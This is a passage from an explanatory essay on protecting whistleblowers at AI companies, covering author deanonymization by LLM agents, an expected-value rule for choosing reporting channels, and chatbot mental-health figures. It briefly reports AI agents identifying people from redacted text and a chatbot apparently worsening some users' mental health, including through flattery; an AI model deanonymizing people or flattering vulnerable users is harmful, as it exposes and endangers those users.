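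Rewriting a text can make its author harder to identify. When the researchers had a model rewrite the articles to remove the features that had identified the author, the score for one suspect fell from 0.83 to 0.56, close to chance. An ordinary paraphrase reduced it only to 0.76. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) also found that rewriting had this effect.

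But rewriting can't hide what the report is about. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents partly redacted transcripts of interviews in which scientists described their research. The agents appear to have identified 9 of 33 scientists by searching the web, although the researchers could check the matches only by hand. They also identified 226 of 338 users of an online forum, for $1 to $4 per attempt, but those profiles were easier to identify than most. The tester's employer has a much easier task because it can start with a list of eight names.

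The company may not need the list to identify her. If she has already objected to the omission in a meeting, she will be the first suspect. The company may also ask to see her phone. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI's security staff asked the three safety researchers the company later dismissed to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had set their chats with an outside researcher to disappear.

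Details that make a report easy to verify also make its author easier to identify. If the Attorney General demands one particular test log a week after she writes to him, the company can work out what he has been told and who could have told him. He could protect her better by demanding the logs of every biological test from the past year, including that one. The company would have more to produce and his staff would have more to read, but the demand would not point so quickly to her eight-person team.

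### Weighing the report against the risk

The tester could use a simple rule to choose a channel. She should report through it if:

chance that the report changes the outcome × value of the change > chance of retaliation × cost of retaliation

These figures are rough guesses. Suppose the model, unless the company changes it, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to an attack that kills 1,000 people. If she values each life at $10 million, removing that risk is worth $1 million. Dismissal would cost her about $600,000 in unvested equity, roughly what an Anthropic engineer might lose. She assumes a 60% chance that the company will retaliate if it knows she reported, close to the share in Beri and Baker's sample.

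- Telling her manager in her own name has a 10% chance of changing the outcome, worth $100,000. The expected cost is 60% of $600,000, or $360,000, so the rule advises against it.
- A confidential report to the Attorney General has a 25% chance, worth $250,000. If the company has a 50% chance of identifying her, the chance of retaliation is 30% and the expected cost is $180,000. The rule favours this report.

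If the chance of an attack were 1 in 1,000, both reports would pass. Since nobody can estimate that chance well, the rule is more useful for comparing channels than for deciding whether to stay silent. It also shows how each reform would help. Anonymity lowers the chance of retaliation, legal remedies reduce the harm it does to the employee, and a recipient who can verify reports is more likely to change the outcome.

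She should count only the difference her own report would make, which is smaller if one of the other seven is likely to report anyway. If she complains to her manager under her own name before writing to the Attorney General, the company will suspect her whatever precautions she takes. Seeing a lawyer before doing either costs little and might show that some of her guesses are badly wrong.

Almost all the benefit in this calculation goes to strangers, while the tester bears the downsides. If she considered only her own interests, she would not report through either channel. Most of the people Beri and Baker studied appear to have reported for moral reasons, but a system that relies on such people will miss many dangers that others notice.

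### A chatbot that makes some users ill

Now suppose the company has published all its tests, but an employee who reviews conversations thinks its chatbot is worsening some users' mental health. She has read perhaps a few hundred troubling conversations, but she has no single missing document to report and doesn't know how those users would have been without the chatbot.

The best-known figures on how common such conversations are come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that in a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, a figure Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* traces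 to OpenAI's chief executive. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculates that this is about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others. The groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added together.

These figures count people who showed signs of distress, and OpenAI did not claim to know how many of them ChatGPT had harmed. Many would have been ill anyway. If the chatbot had caused 5% of the possible cases of psychosis or mania, that would be 28,000 people in a week, but without them the share of users showing these signs would have fallen only from 0.07% to 0.0665%. An employee reading conversations could not notice the difference.

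She could also easily mistake false alarms for real cases. OpenAI warns that when a condition is rare, even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If 0.07% of a million users had the condition, that would be 700 people. A detector that found 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 630 people correctly and 9,993 incorrectly, so only about 6% of its alerts would be correct.

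To find out whether the chatbot does harm, investigators need the company's usage records, which show who used which version and for how long. They also need a comparison group. This could be similar people who don't use chatbots, in which case investigators need medical data from outside the company, or users whom the company randomly gave a different version. Doctors' reports, pooled and analysed with a measure like the proportional reporting ratio, could suggest where to look, but only if doctors ask their patients about chatbots.

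OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut by 65% the rate of responses that fell short of its mental health guidelines. Clinicians who reviewed difficult conversations found 39% fewer undesired responses from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time across categories. These results are encouraging, but they measure ChatGPT's responses, not the effects on the people who read them.

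The employee's report is therefore most useful if it tells an authority which records exist. An investigator can do very little with the claim that "the chatbot is making people ill." The employee would do much better to report that in March the company gave half of a group of users a less flattering version of the chatbot, and that those users' crisis conversations fell by a fifth. An authority could then demand the records of that experiment and have independent researchers check them.

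But she would have fewer channels than the tester. SB 53 does not count harm spread over separate incidents, so the Attorney General could protect her only if she suspected a violation of some other law. The AI Office would accept her report, but she would face the same problem as anyone else with a California contract.

### Secrets, trivial reports and trust

Transformer notes that executives fear staff will release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. The fear is reasonable, since a frontier developer's rivals would pay a great deal for some of those secrets. LawAI proposes protecting only confidential reports to a government office, and this would work best if the office already had experience handling sensitive information about AI. Some risk would remain because government offices also have leaks and break-ins, but the tester's report would contain a test result, which is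 worth far less to a rival than the model's weights.

Companies already share confidential information selectively. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic agreed to give staff from METR, the non-profit that examined the Hugging Face attack, "employee-like access" to its systems, while withholding details such as model architectures (their internal designs). This compromise works for many reports but would exclude some important ones. The three dismissed OpenAI researchers said they had raised concerns internally about new architectures that might make models harder to understand and control. A recipient without access to architecture details could not assess that danger, so at least one authority should be allowed to receive them.

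Trivial and mistaken reports are a more practical problem. Beri and Baker argue that the number of false reports matters less than how often they succeed. If authorities punish companies over false tips, companies have less reason to obey the law, since they may be fined either way. A false tip that investigators discard mainly wastes their time, but the time adds up. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that only 30 to 50 people sift tips at the SEC, which would be about 500 to 830 tips each at the 2024 volume.

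An AI office could spot weak reports faster by asking each reporter for the model's name, the date and the records that would confirm the claim. Beri and Baker propose an advice service to help people work out whether they have reasonable cause before they file. Such a service should reduce trivial reports more fairly than a high legal threshold, which would also deter people who have good evidence but are unsure of the law.

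The effect on trust within teams is harder to judge. If any colleague might report a conversation, researchers may become less frank or stop writing down awkward results, and the tester's whole case depends on a log that somebody kept. Rules requiring companies to record their safety tests and keep the records would help, and so would a separate channel for reporting honest mistakes, like the one pilots have.

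Punishing people who speak up can damage trust at least as much. The dismissed OpenAI researchers warned that their firings had made former colleagues more afraid to speak, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI denies firing them for raising safety concerns, but colleagues who believe the researchers may keep quiet even if the researchers are wrong. Questioning all eight people on the tester's team to find out who wrote the report would probably do more harm than she did by sending it. The company could avoid this by investigating the missing result without trying to identify who reported it.
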